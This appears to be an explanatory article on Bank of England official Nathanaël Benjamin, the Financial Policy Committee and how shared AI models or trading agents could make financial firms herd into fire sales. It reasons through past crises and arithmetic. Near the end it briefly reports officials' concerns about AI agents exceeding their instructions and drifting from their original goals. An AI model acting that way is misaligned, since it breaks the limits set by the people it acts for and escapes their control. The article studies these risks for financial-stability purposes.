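# Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank of England and AI-driven herding in financial markets

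## Who is Nathanaël Benjamin, and what has he said about AI?

Nathanaël Benjamin is the Bank of England's Executive Director for Financial Stability Strategy and Risk and a member of its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which identifies and acts on risks to the UK financial system as a whole. One of those risks is that many banks, funds and trading firms could come to rely on similar artificial intelligence (AI) models that use similar data from the same few suppliers. If they do, they may all try to sell at the same moment, which may worsen a fall in prices that the market could otherwise have absorbed.

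Benjamin himself raised part of this concern in January 2024, five weeks after joining the FPC, when he told Members of Parliament that AI might lead financial firms to herd. He did not say why. The explanation based on similar models comes from a paper the FPC published in April 2025 and from speeches by his colleagues. Benjamin sat on the committee, but it would be a mistake to quote the paper's argument as his own.

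### Career

Benjamin has a doctorate in applied probability from Oxford and has worked on financial risk for public authorities for more than twenty years. According to the Bank of England's official biography, *Nathanaël Benjamin*, he joined the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's main financial regulator, in 2004. He spent 2008 to 2010 on secondment at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and on his return ran the division that equipped the Bank to stress-test the major banks together. From 2015 he headed the team that oversees financial risk on the Bank's own balance sheet, and in 2020 he was interim chief financial officer.

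From October 2021 to December 2023 he was Executive Director for Authorisations, Regulatory Technology and International Supervision, with a staff that the Bank of England's *Curriculum Vitae* puts at about 300. His directorate decided on applications from firms and senior managers and supervised foreign banks in the UK. Maddock-Jones's *BoE appoints Nathanaël Benjamin to Financial Policy Committee* describes the "regulatory technology" in his title as technology and data that supported the regulator's own processes. That part of his job did not involve supervising other people's AI.

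The Bank of England (2023) announced Benjamin's appointment to his present post on 6 November 2023. He took over from Sarah Breeden, who had been promoted to Deputy Governor, as MNI's *BOE Appoints Insider Benjamin To FPC, Exec Director* noted. Breeden has since spoken about AI and markets at more length than he has. His first term on the FPC ended on 3 December 2026. The next day the Bank said that its Governor, Andrew Bailey, had reappointed him until 3 December 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Reappoints Nathanaël Benjamin to FPC Through Dec. 3, 2029* (2026).

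Benjamin is one of the FPC's thirteen members, alongside five other Bank officials, five outsiders, the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority and a Treasury representative without a vote. He also runs the directorate that prepares the analysis on which the committee bases its judgments. Because his staff contribute to much of what the FPC publishes, it is easy to mistake the committee's statements for his own.

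### What the FPC does, and the words it uses

The FPC dates from the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Benjamin (2025) explained the reasoning behind it in *Picking what matters*, a speech to investment managers that June. He said that a system of individually sound firms can still be unsound. When a firm sells assets to protect its own balance sheet, it drives down their price, and every other holder takes a loss. The firm's supervisor may see nothing wrong, because the sale was prudent for that firm. Someone has to look at the combined effect of all the sales, which is also why herding is a matter for a committee like the FPC.

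The committee can make recommendations to almost any UK authority. It sets a buffer of extra capital that banks build up in good times and can draw on in bad ones, and it can limit risky mortgage lending. Benjamin also counted public communication among its tools, because a firm that hears of a problem may deal with it without being told to. On that view, an official who names a risk in front of MPs is already doing a little to address it.

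The Bank's accounts of market stress often refer to *herding*, which means many market participants buying or selling the same things at the same time. They also refer to *correlated positions*, which are holdings at different firms that gain or lose value together. Firms with correlated positions don't necessarily herd, since they may all hold the same gilts (UK government bonds) for years, but they tend to herd when something forces them all to sell.

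Investors are often forced to sell because of *leverage*, which means investing with borrowed money or derivatives, so that gains and losses are large relative to the investor's own funds. Suppose a fund puts up £5 million, borrows £95 million and holds £100 million of gilts. A 2% fall in the price costs it £2 million, or 40% of its own money. Funds often borrow against gilts through *repo*, a short-term loan secured on a security such as a government bond. After the fall, the lender may make a *margin call*, a demand for more collateral because the position has lost value or become riskier. A fund without spare cash has to sell gilts to meet the call. Its sales push the price down further, and other funds then face margin calls. This is an example of *procyclicality*, the tendency of a rule or behaviour to strengthen an upswing or a downturn already under way.

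That spiral can happen without AI, or even computers, so anyone who worries about AI and herding has to explain what AI would add to it.

### From operational homework to herding

In July 2022, when he was still supervising foreign banks, Benjamin treated AI as a matter of operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep providing its services when systems fail or somebody attacks them. In *New tides*, a speech to the banking trade body UK Finance, Benjamin (2022) told international banks to finish "their operational resilience homework" before they adopted AI, moved to the cloud or went into crypto-assets on a large scale. The advice was for each bank individually. In the same speech he complained about groups of clients with similar exposures who could not get out when markets turned, but he was talking about concentrated trades and poor risk management, and did not connect them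 with technology.

Benjamin first mentioned "herding" when he was appointed to the FPC. The Treasury Committee, the House of Commons committee that scrutinises the Bank, sent him written questions due back in December 2023, the last of which asked for any risks he had not yet covered. He put AI and machine learning first in his answer, in *Questionnaire for Nathanaël Benjamin on their appointment to the FPC*. He expected significant benefits, including better risk management, but wrote that wider adoption "could conceivably" pose risks to the whole system, "for example by amplifying herding or broader procyclical behaviours", or by increasing cyber risk and interconnectedness. He said it was not clear to him that sectoral regulation was keeping pace, and that the FPC would consider the subject in 2024.

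His claim that AI might amplify herding is tentative and fairly modest, since he takes for granted that markets already herd. AI was also not what worried him most. Asked in the questionnaire where he disagreed with the committee's consensus, he chose private equity and private credit, which he wanted the FPC to focus on harder.

MPs followed up on the AI answer when he appeared before the Treasury Committee on 9 January 2024, and the committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) contains his fullest statement on the subject. Harriett Baldwin, who was chairing, asked how the FPC would deal with growing risks from AI. Benjamin replied that the public and private sectors were "still in the foothills" of understanding it (he had used the same image for the digital era in 2022), and then divided the risks into two groups.

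Some of the risks are to individual firms. If machines take decisions that people used to take, the quality and safety of those decisions may change, which is a question for the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. Other risks are to the financial system as a whole, and Benjamin named three. The first was that AI might cause some "herding of behaviours across different players" in finance, or procyclical behaviour. The others were greater dependence on the outside companies that supply AI software, and cyber attack.

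Benjamin mentioned both herding and dependence on suppliers in this answer, but he did not connect them. The link, according to the argument about similar models, is that firms act alike because they use the same models, or models with the same origins. He may well have had this in mind, but at the hearing he did not mention common models or common data, explain how a model's output would become a trade, or say which markets might be most exposed. He named the risk to MPs and added that "much more work needs to be done, including by us".

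Drew Hendry, another member, asked how long that work would take. Benjamin expected the use of AI to take several years to settle, and pointed out that firms were using it far less than they might in future. On whether that showed enough urgency, he said AI had risen among the Bank's priorities, but he gave no date and described no planned measures. He had also told Baldwin that the work would run across the whole Bank, with financial stability as one part.

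### How to choose what to worry about

In his June 2025 speech, *Picking what matters*, Benjamin mentioned AI four times, each time briefly, and did not repeat the argument of the paper on AI that the FPC had already published. He said that digitalisation and AI were creating "new opportunities and new operational risks". He listed AI, with climate change and the concentration of critical suppliers, among the risks that the FPC had recently been assessing. He also named it as a technology that good regulation could help firms adopt safely, and as something small businesses might invest in if they could raise the money. He discussed correlated positions in a passage on the growth of non-banks (financial institutions such as hedge funds and pension funds), but did not mention AI there.

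The speech matters more for its account of how the FPC decides what deserves its attention. Benjamin described three modes of work. In the first the committee identifies a risk and asks whether it threatens the services that households and businesses need from the financial system. If it does, the committee decides whether and how to act. If it does not, or if others have the problem in hand, the committee monitors it. Four rules of thumb govern the sorting:

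- Is the issue systemic, both in the structure of the financial system and under plausible scenarios?
- Are other authorities already dealing with most of it?
- More broadly, is mitigation under way?
- Has anything changed materially?

Benjamin argued that no one can predict every crisis, and that an authority that tried to build resilience against all of them would create what some have called the "stability of the graveyard". It would stifle long-term growth, and a weaker economy is less resilient. So for each risk, the committee has to judge whether to strengthen the system beforehand or keep tools such as emergency lending ready for when a shock hits. He ruled out any policy that the committee thought would lower long-term growth.

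Benjamin placed AI under the first mode, among the things the committee was still assessing, and he did not put AI-driven herding through the four questions. It fits them slightly awkwardly. Under the second question, many AI problems would go to the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority, because they can examine how a given firm uses a given model. They are less well placed to see that forty firms' models would all sell in the same hour, which is the FPC's business by Benjamin's reasoning about the sum of the parts. The first question is harder to answer. Whether AI herding counts as systemic "under plausible scenarios" depends on how much trading firms hand over to such models and how alike the models are. If the committee waits for clear evidence on both, the answer to the last question, about material change, may already be obvious by then.

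### Since then

Benjamin's later remarks on AI have been about other things. In December 2025 he gave a speech to business people in Newcastle, which the Bank of England published as *Removing Frictions*. He said AI could "reshape productivity growth" if the financial sector adopted it responsibly, and the obstacles he discussed were the cost of cyber-defence and the UK's ageing payment systems. He also said the FPC worries about too little risk-taking in good times as well as about shocks in bad ones. In his speeches of July 2025 and July 2026, he discussed leverage and liquidity at length but did not argue that AI makes either worse.

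In July 2026 he went back to the Treasury Committee with Bailey and two outside members of the FPC. By then Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good at finding flaws in software, had pushed AI up the Bank's agenda. Benjamin's main answer on AI in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) is about cyber risk. He said the big danger was how quickly such models could find weaknesses in firms' systems, and so how quickly firms would have to patch them. Defenders usually get access to new models before attackers do, which gives them some time, but hurried upgrades can also bring systems down. He also wondered whether there would be enough water to cool the data centres that markets were expecting. He said he had no concerns about the openness of the four technology suppliers about to come under direct supervision.

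Bailey, not Benjamin, talked about trading at that hearing. He distinguished the cyber threat from the risks in how banks use AI, and said that banks' use of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over several steps with limited human direction) to trade for them was "still more talk than actuality". His worry about this was who is legally liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. Neither he nor Benjamin raised herding in these exchanges.

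The committee has nonetheless kept the subject open. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), a letter to Bailey dated 28 October, thanks the FPC for its work on AI, "including on operational resilience and market stability", and welcomes the inclusion of these risks in the committee's newly revised medium-term priorities. Benjamin has spoken most often about AI's effects on operational resilience. The committee is now also formally considering its effects on market stability, including herding, and his directorate is responsible for preparing that analysis.

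## What had earlier crises taught the Bank about firms acting alike?

The Bank of England had reasons to worry about firms acting alike well before it worried about AI. Benjamin and his colleagues drew these reasons from crises between 2007 and 2022, and none of their explanations depends on AI. In a footnote to his June 2025 speech, Benjamin gave an economic reason, which is that a prudent sale by one firm can hurt others because financial firms do not "internalise the effects of their actions on other entities". The seller does not bear the other holders' losses, so it has no reason to consider them.

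### One fund, then a hundred

Suppose a fund has £10 million of its own money, borrows £90 million through repo and holds £100 million of gilts, so its leverage is 10. Its lender will lend at most £90 against every £100 of gilts. The £10 difference is the *haircut*, which protects the lender if the fund fails and the gilts then sell for less than expected.

If gilt prices fall by 2%, the fund loses £2 million. Its own money shrinks to £8 million, and its leverage rises to 12.25 (£98 million divided by £8 million) even though it has bought nothing. The lender will advance only £88.2 million against £98 million of gilts, so it makes a margin call for the £1.8 million shortfall. The fund can pay this from spare cash if it has enough, but otherwise it has to sell £18 million of gilts. Each £1 of gilts it sells repays £1 of debt but also reduces the amount it can borrow by 90p, so the shortfall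 shrinks by only 10p. After the sale it holds £80 million of gilts with £8 million of its own money, and its leverage is back to 10.

If the price falls by a fraction p, a fund that wants to keep its leverage at L has to sell (L − 1) × p of its original holding. After a 2% fall, a fund with leverage of 2 has to sell 2% of its holding, while one with leverage of 10 has to sell 18% and one with leverage of 20 has to sell 38%.

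For one fund this is sensible and does almost no harm. Now suppose that a hundred identical funds get the same margin call on the same morning. They sell £1.8 billion of gilts between them, and buyers will take that much only at a price 1% lower. Each fund loses another £0.8 million and has to sell another £7.2 million of gilts. If prices keep responding in proportion, the third round of sales is about £2.6 million a fund, and the loop fades out. But suppose the market is thinner, and the price has to fall by 3% before buyers will take the first £1.8 billion. Then the second sale comes to £21.6 million a fund, which is bigger than the first. (One fund selling alone in that thinner market would have moved the price by three hundredths of one per cent.)

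So the outcome depends on how much the funds hold in total, and with how much leverage, relative to what buyers can absorb. No fund's risk manager can see that from inside the firm. The funds in the illustration only have to own the same asset on similar terms. They don't copy each other and needn't know the others exist.

### Haircuts and hidden leverage

Lenders can make the loop worse by raising haircuts partway through it. In *Late call*, a speech to the derivatives industry, Benjamin (2024) argued that haircuts in some markets are too low in good times, which lets leverage build up, and then rise sharply once prices start to move. If the lender in the illustration raised its haircut from 10% to 12% after the price fall, the fund would have to sell about £31 million of gilts instead of £18 million. The average haircut on nine types of securities at the core of the 2008 crisis rose much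 more, from under 1% in mid-2007 to almost 50% a year later.

After that crisis, regulators made firms post far more collateral against their trades. Benjamin thought this had made the system safer, but the collateral that protects a bank against a client's default also leaves the client more exposed to sudden demands for cash. These demands include *variation margin*, which covers losses that have already happened, and *initial margin*, which, like a haircut, covers losses that might happen next. Both go up in a crisis. Benjamin wanted margins high enough in calm periods that they would not have to jump later, but not so high that firms would find it too expensive to insure themselves against ordinary business risks.

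Lenders also need to know what else a client owes, but they often lack that information. Archegos, a US investment firm that collapsed in 2021, had used borrowed money and total return swaps to build enormous positions in a handful of shares. In a total return swap, a bank passes on the gains and losses on a share that the client does not own. Archegos spread its swaps across several banks, none of which understood the full size of its bets. Benjamin called this "hidden leverage". When two of the shares fell sharply, Archegos could not meet its margin calls, and its lenders herded, selling the same shares into a falling market. Archegos lost about $20 billion and the banks about $10 billion.

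### The dash for cash, gas traders and pension funds

In March 2020, as Covid spread, investors around the world tried to turn their assets into cash at the same time. Margin calls caused much of the damage in this "dash for cash". Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of many derivatives trades, normally asked for about $25 billion of variation margin a day, but on the worst day they asked for $140 billion. Non-banks in the UK had to find about £15 billion in two weeks, according to Benjamin, and insurers and pension funds sold gilts to raise cash. Some firms withdrew money from money market funds, which investors treat almost like bank accounts, and those funds came close to suspending withdrawals.

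A fund that owns gilts outright can raise cash by borrowing against them instead of selling them, and if enough funds can do that, the loop stops. Benjamin (2025), in *Getting liquidity where it is needed*, explained that this failed in 2020 because dealer banks could not meet the non-banks' demand for repo. Central banks had already supplied the banking system with plenty of cash, but not enough of it reached the firms that needed it.

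Two years later, gas traders ran into trouble with a cautious strategy. They owned gas they had not yet sold, and had sold gas futures to protect themselves if the price fell. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the price soared. Their gas was worth more, but their futures were losing money, and they had to pay margin on the futures within a day. In the first half of 2022, average daily variation margin calls were more than sixteen times their level in 2019–2020. Many traders met these calls by cutting their hedges, which left them less protected in a volatile market.

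The gilt crisis of September 2022 began with pension schemes trying to reduce risk. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds hold gilts, partly with borrowed money, so that a scheme's assets move in line with the pensions it has promised. Many schemes had made similar promises, so their LDI funds held similar gilts. Lenders asked the funds for haircuts that averaged only 0.25%, which put almost no limit on leverage. In four days the yield on 30-year gilts (which rises when the price falls) rose more than twice as much as in any four-day period since 2000. The LDI funds could not meet their margin calls and had to sell gilts. Benjamin cited an estimate that these forced sales took about 7 percentage points off gilt prices, roughly half the total fall. The Bank of England then bought gilts until the selling stopped.

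The pension schemes behind the funds were becoming more solvent at the time and could afford to rescue them, but they could not sell other assets and move the cash quickly enough. Both crises had the same loop, but they called for different remedies. More lending would not have solved the LDI funds' problem because, as Benjamin pointed out, they needed less leverage, whereas the firms caught in 2020 had needed to borrow more.

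### What fifty firms said they would do

In June 2023 the Bank launched its system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES) to find out in advance how such reactions would combine. It asked around 50 banks and non-banks how each would act over the same ten imaginary working days, in which gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, corporate bond prices fell and a mid-sized hedge fund went bust (Bank of England, 2024). The Bank then made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' combined responses, and asked them again.

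In the exercise, non-banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls, and many had assumed they could borrow more through repo. The banks agreed to renew nearly all their existing loans but would offer new repo to fewer than 20% of the non-bank clients. The banks had the money to lend, and many were willing to borrow more from the Bank of England if necessary. They held back mainly because they feared that clients would default, and the Bank gave this as an example of how "individually prudent behaviour" can affect a whole market. Benjamin added in July 2025 that many of the loans carried no haircut, which left the banks no cushion if clients defaulted.

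In this scenario the refusals did little direct damage, because most non-banks could meet the calls from their own resources, chiefly by pledging securities. LDI funds were in much better shape than in 2022, because on the FPC's recommendation they now hold enough collateral to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. Problems began when they asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion to rebuild those buffers. In most cases fund managers had instructions to sell particular assets almost regardless of price, and much of the selling was in corporate bonds. Banks would take only about £4 billion of good-quality sterling corporate bonds onto their books, and other buyers were slow to arrive, so prices had to fall fast. The buffer rule had protected gilts, but it had also helped to shift some of the forced selling into a market less able to absorb it.

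The gilt market held up, but with little spare capacity. Sales used about 70% of the banks' appetite for gilts at the spreads they were then charging, and selling roughly another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

These answers were hypothetical, and the Bank warned against treating them as a forecast. Bankers might well be more cautious in a real crisis than they said they would be. The positions are also out of date. In October 2023, the starting point for the exercise, hedge funds lent more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. Breeden (2026), in *Gilt edged resilience*, put their net borrowing at £85 billion. She said a similar scenario could now add £5 billion of gilt sales, more than doubling the original total and exhausting the banks' capacity to buy.

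Breeden also gave some evidence on the other side. Gilt trading stayed orderly after the US tariff announcements of April 2025, although she thought it had come close to becoming disorderly. It also stayed orderly after war broke out in the Middle East in 2026, even though hedge funds cut their leverage significantly. Many leveraged firms can sell at once without starting a spiral if there are enough buyers.

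The Bank can now lend directly to non-banks through its Contingent Non-Bank Financial Institution Repo Facility. It would use the facility in severe market dysfunction, when so many buyers or lenders have withdrawn that a market can no longer handle trades at prices that reflect value. A pension fund could then raise cash without selling its gilts. Benjamin said the facility was for extraordinary situations, and that he would still prefer the money to reach non-banks through ordinary banks. Only insurers, pension funds and LDI funds can qualify, which excludes hedge funds, whose borrowing has grown quickly.

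### Should the rules follow the fund or the trade?

Regulators could limit each hedge fund's leverage (*entity-based* regulation) or set terms for particular kinds of trade, whoever makes them (*activity-based* regulation). Benjamin (2026) argued for activity-based regulation in a July speech, *It's all about the role of money*.

Benjamin argued that the authorities have to care whether each bank is sound because banks create money, in the form of deposits that people expect to get back in full. Hedge funds do not create money, and if one fails, its investors take the loss, while bank capital should absorb any loss to the banks that lent to it. The public does need the gilt and repo markets to keep working. He also doubted that a limit on each fund would achieve this, because hedge funds move leverage between strategies and might keep their gilt trades while cutting back on something else.

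In support, he cited a Bank staff blog post, *A simple model of the effects of entity and activity constraints* (Fernandes, Kalsi and colleagues, 2024), which compared the two approaches using a simple model of how a manager chooses a portfolio. In the model, limits on whole funds led managers to swap lower-risk investments for higher-risk ones. Limits on specific investments could avoid this. The model shows that the side effect is possible, but not how large it would be among real funds.

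The Bank is considering two main reforms to gilt repo along these lines. One is a minimum haircut on loans that firms make directly to each other. The other is to send more repo through clearing houses, which would collect margin from both sides and let dealers offset more of their trades against each other, giving them room to lend more.

Benjamin made an exception to his preference only for money market funds. Their own weaknesses can damage core funding markets, so regulators set rules for the funds themselves. It is hard to limit the exception to these funds, because the buffer that helped LDI funds through the SWES is also a rule about a type of fund. Hedge funds may now account for as much as 60% of gilt trading, by the estimate that Breeden used, and it isn't obvious why they should be treated differently. Benjamin's best answer is probably that a regulator can work out what buffer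 LDI funds need because they do much the same job in the same market. A large hedge fund runs dozens of strategies in many countries, so a single leverage figure is a poor guide to what it would have to sell.

The financial industry has objected to the activity rules themselves. The Bank of England's *Enhancing the resilience of the gilt repo market* (2026) summarises 40 written responses to its proposals. Most respondents opposed minimum haircuts, arguing that they would raise the cost of holding gilts and could push business into other markets or instruments. They expected compulsory clearing to have a similar effect, with some business perhaps moving to total return swaps. Many also warned that clearing houses raise their margin requirements when markets become volatile, which could worsen the loop that the reform is meant to stop. Market contacts told the Bank that in September 2022 some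 dealers had given clients extra time to deliver collateral, whereas a clearing house would have had to treat a late payment as a possible default.

The respondents gave few figures for this. Breeden replied that haircuts outside clearing houses also rise in a crisis, and that the effect can be greatest when they start from zero, as half of them do. She suspected that some are at zero because dealers compete for business. But the objection about swaps is a problem for Benjamin's position, since Archegos hid much of its leverage through swaps. A limit on a fund may push it into riskier assets, and a limit on one kind of trade may push it into another that regulators can see less of. The Bank will have to address this in the reform roadmap it expects to publish in the first half of 2027.

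### French bonds in autumn 2026

A few weeks after Benjamin's speech, hedge funds began to lose money on French government bonds. *Haircuts Are Becoming the Price of Leverage* (2026), an article on the trade site HedgeCo.Net, described crowded bets that gaps between European bond yields would close, but the gaps widened. French ten-year yields rose by 0.68 percentage points in October, and the gap between French and German yields was the largest since 2011.

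The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, attributed part of the rise to hedge funds reducing their leverage. It noted that many government bond markets now contain leveraged hedge funds "pursuing similar trading strategies across jurisdictions". The Bank based its cautious claim about France on "market intelligence", meaning reports from its market contacts, and also blamed uncertainty about French politics and public finances. Benjamin could cite an estimate of how much of the price fall in the LDI crisis came from forced sales, but the Bank's summary has no such figure for France.

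Some of the managers who lost money on French bonds then reduced their positions in other markets, including gilt repo, according to Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms*. The effect on the UK was small, and the Bank reported that gilts and gilt repo both continued to trade well. Still, the episode is a fair test of the case for regulating activities. A minimum haircut on gilt repo would not have limited the French positions where the losses began, though a limit on each fund's total leverage might have. The haircut could only have reduced how much borrowing against gilts the same funds had to unwind after those losses.

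## How could similar AI models make markets move together?

In 2022, LDI funds held similar gilts because the pension schemes behind them had made similar promises. AI could lead firms with much less in common to trade alike. The FPC explained how in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). Benjamin was one of the twelve voting members who issued it.

The Bank of England suggested that firms might take increasingly correlated positions if many of them used a few open-source or vendor-provided models, relied on the same data sets, or built their own models with very similar designs. If markets then came under stress, the leveraged firms might have to sell at the same time. Benjamin had listed herding and dependence on suppliers as separate risks in January 2024, and the Bank now linked them, though it called the practical implications uncertain. It cited a consultation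 by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in which stakeholders ranked herding and market concentration as the top risks of generative AI for capital markets. The consultation recorded stakeholders' concerns rather than observed cases of herding.

### What correlation does to the total

Some arithmetic shows why the committee cares about correlation. Suppose n firms trade the same bond. Each firm's daily order (positive for a purchase, negative for a sale) averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ, the usual measure of how far a number strays from its average. Every pair of orders has a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the orders are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the net order is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², so its standard deviation is

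σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

For 100 firms with ρ = 0, this is 10σ, because most purchases and sales cancel out. With ρ = 0.3, it is about 55σ. Even ρ = 0.05, which would be hard to notice between any two firms, gives 24σ. Adding more firms doesn't help much either. If the number of firms rises from 100 to 1,000, the net order grows about threefold when ρ = 0, but almost tenfold when ρ = 0.3.

A shared model can make net orders swing more even if only some firms use it. If 30 of the 100 firms use the same model and always place the same order, while the other 70 trade independently, the net order has a standard deviation of 31σ. If those 30 firms are split equally between three unrelated models, it falls to 19σ. The size of the swings therefore depends on the number of models as well as the number of firms using each one.

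This illustration leaves out a great deal. Real firms differ in size, and correlations tend to rise in a crisis. The formula doesn't include prices or leverage, so it can't show the loop of forced sales. It also excludes everyone outside the group, who may buy what the group is selling. The formula takes ρ as given, but the dispute is about how much AI would raise it.

### One model in many firms

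Few financial firms can afford to build a foundation model, a model trained on so much data that it can serve many different purposes. In *Engaging with the machine*, a speech in Hong Kong, Breeden (2024) thought the cost would push the industry towards oligopoly. In that year's survey of UK financial firms, the top three providers supplied 44% of the third-party AI models in use, up from 18% in 2022, though this covers AI for every purpose, not just trading. Breeden argued that firms using the same models to trade could crowd into the same trades, and that losses could force firms that had borrowed to fund those trades to sell.

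Language models may help trading algorithms pick up subtle relationships between words, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that monitors the global financial system. Suppose 40 asset managers use the same model to read central bank statements, and one statement contains an ambiguous sentence about inflation. Human analysts would probably disagree about it. For nearly all 40 managers, the model classifies it as a hint of higher interest rates, and they consider selling gilts within the same few minutes without having copied anyone. If the model is right, gilt prices reach the correct level sooner, which is one of the benefits the FPC expects from AI. If it is wrong, nearly all the managers make the same mistake, and few are left to buy the gilts the others want to sell.

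But one model can give different answers to different firms, because each firm will give it its own instructions, data and limits. A pension fund that needs income in thirty years may want to buy gilts when yields rise, while a hedge fund with a one-week horizon may want to sell. The FPC also cited an FSB suggestion that AI could let investment managers offer clients more customised options, which might reduce correlations. Differences like these could bring ρ close to zero or below it.

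I would expect them to help least when they are needed most, if the past is a guide.

In March 2020, insurers, pension funds and other investors with very different aims all wanted cash at the same time. Tailoring a model's answers to each client also doesn't correct a factual error in the model, which reaches every client whatever they asked for.

Market contacts told the FPC that principal trading firms (which trade with their own money) and systematic hedge funds tend to develop their models in-house. These firms are the most likely to let AI trade for them, so a shared vendor model is a more plausible problem for asset managers' research than for high-speed trading.

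### Common data and common suppliers

Firms that build their own models may still train them on the same data. The FSB noted that large data companies, whose data often feed predictive models in financial markets, have been buying up smaller ones. The makers of pre-trained models often don't disclose what data they used, so two firms may be unable to tell how much their models overlap.

Models trained on the same history can also share its gaps. Good data are scarce in many markets, and the FPC warned that neural networks may behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those in their training data. If a hundred funds train their models on the same calm years, a crisis will fall outside the training data of every model at once. The funds won't necessarily react in the same way, since unexpected behaviour could also lead them to trade differently from one another. They are more likely to sell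 together because they have all underestimated how far prices can fall, borrowed too much and then faced margin calls.

The FPC gave the example of many firms relying on the same open-source components or data libraries. An undetected flaw could lead them all to misprice credit, and their eventual losses could then reduce lending to the wider economy. The committee compared this with 2008, when collective mispricing of risk had helped to fuel a debt bubble. The comparison shows how much damage a shared misjudgement can do, but the earlier mispricing happened without AI and built up over years rather than hours.

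A supplier can also fail, and even a firm with its own models may rent the computing power to run them. As an example, the FPC cited a flawed update from the cyber security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which caused IT outages around the world and interrupted some banking and payment services. The committee was thinking mainly of services such as payments, but the equivalent in a market would be dealers' pricing models all failing at once. The dealers would stop quoting prices, and sellers would find nobody to trade with, even though no dealer had decided to sell.

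A supplier could also change a model without breaking it. If a new version rates corporate debt as riskier, every client that installs it starts treating that debt as riskier on the same morning. In 2024, Breeden drew a similar distinction between a supplier's failure and a firm's reliance on a model that it cannot properly inspect. In its November 2026 report, the Bank of England said that AI was deepening interconnections "through common technologies and providers", but it was discussing cyber and operational risks, not trading.

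### Similar risk models

Two firms that bought a bond for different reasons can still sell it for the same reason. Suppose two funds each aim to lose no more than £1 million on a typical bad day. One holds gilts because it expects inflation to fall, and the other because gilts look cheap compared with German bonds. Their risk models put a typical bad day for gilts at a 1% fall, so each fund holds the maximum of £100 million. If the models raise that figure to 1.5%, the limit drops to about £67 million and both funds sell a third of their gilts, even though neither has faced a margin call or changed its reason for holding them.

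The FSB reported that vendors of risk management services were using AI models more widely, so firms may increasingly buy similar warnings. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), Jonathan Hall, a former trader and an external member of the FPC, gave older examples of the selling that can follow. He was speaking for himself, not the committee. In flash crashes, he said, high-frequency firms set off a self-reinforcing wave of selling. Similar stop-losses, rules for closing a position once it has lost a set amount, can have the same effect. Hall worried that this behaviour might spread to algorithms with much larger positions.

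The FPC also suggested that better use of data could leave fewer leveraged firms caught out by price moves, which would make fire-sales rarer or smaller. This is convincing if funds respond to better forecasts by borrowing less in the first place. It is less convincing if funds only get an earlier warning, because those that get it at the same time will still sell together, even if they do it earlier.

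### Why separate systems might converge

Hall's main argument applies even without a shared model or supplier. He imagined a neural network called "Val", which learns from past prices and economic data to estimate what assets are worth, then buys underpriced assets and sells overpriced ones. If Val beats human traders, investors move their money to it and the humans leave the market. Hall had already seen this happen on a small scale. Early in his career, traders tried to make money by lining up orders before US employment figures came out and racing to place the right one, but no sensible person now expects that to work.

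As more money follows a strategy, each trade earns less, and firms need more leverage to keep up their returns. The industry also settles on the best way to build such a system. Once the leading models can absorb all the readable data, Hall argued, nobody has a financial incentive to back a different kind. Human traders can each take in only so much, so they notice different things, and that variety helps a market survive surprises. A market full of Vals would be more efficient, but without that variety it would be less able to survive them.

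Hall also doubted that each model would be reliable on its own. In a well-known experiment, researchers altered a picture of a panda in ways people couldn't see, and a neural network confidently identified it as a gibbon. Hall asked whether a tiny change in prices could similarly flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". The people in charge would struggle to tell whether the model had made a mistake or spotted something they had missed. That uncertainty could lose one firm money, but if many firms' models flip together, the resulting price fall may look like confirmation that the models were right.

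His precedent was Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders. In the mid-1990s its success led banks and other funds to hire mathematicians to trade in a similar way, so firms could end up with similar trades without using LTCM's software. Hall, a physicist with no financial experience, thought this was probably why he got his first job. LTCM nearly collapsed after the Russian crisis of 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. The fund's risk calculations had not gone back far enough to include the extreme volatility of 1987.

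Hall acknowledged that much of this was intuition. He accepted that AI traders might form an equally diverse market if they used different data and settings and aimed at different time horizons. He also thought it quite possible that new models would make markets more varied at first and less varied later.

His argument holds only if there is a best way to build a trading model and everyone finds it. Market contacts told the FPC for its 2025 paper that no single technique generally outperformed the others, or even their firms' older strategies. Convergence would also create an opportunity, since a fund that bought whenever all the Vals were selling could do very well. But the fund would first have to survive years of doing worse than the Vals, and investors rarely wait that long.

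### When agents place the orders

In a June 2026 speech at a European Central Bank forum, *Agents of change*, Breeden said that AI agents could amplify volatility if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" (Breeden, 2026). Agents from different suppliers could do that too, so this concern was broader than the one in her 2024 speech, which was about shared models and providers. She added that trading firms were so far using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

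The change matters because an agent with permission to trade removes the delays and disagreements that come with human decisions. In the example of the 40 asset managers, a person at each firm still decides whether to sell. Some will disagree with the model and others will respond late, which keeps ρ down.

Agents can also react to each other. Hall cited a concern from researchers at Berkeley that systems that learn alongside each other may amplify one another's behaviour. Agents that start with nothing in common might then still end up herding.

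The FPC discussed agents again in its November 2026 report. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the committee's concern that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits as well as investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted. A household might want its agent to move its savings out of a bank at the first sign of trouble, but if enough households' agents did this, they could help cause a bank run.

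Breeden thought the danger would be greater if agents drifted from their original goals. Such drift is a serious control problem, but it could either increase or reduce herding. Agents that drifted in different directions would become less alike, so drift would add to herding mainly if it had a common cause, such as a shared underlying model or the same profit opportunities in the same market.

### Collusion and exploitation

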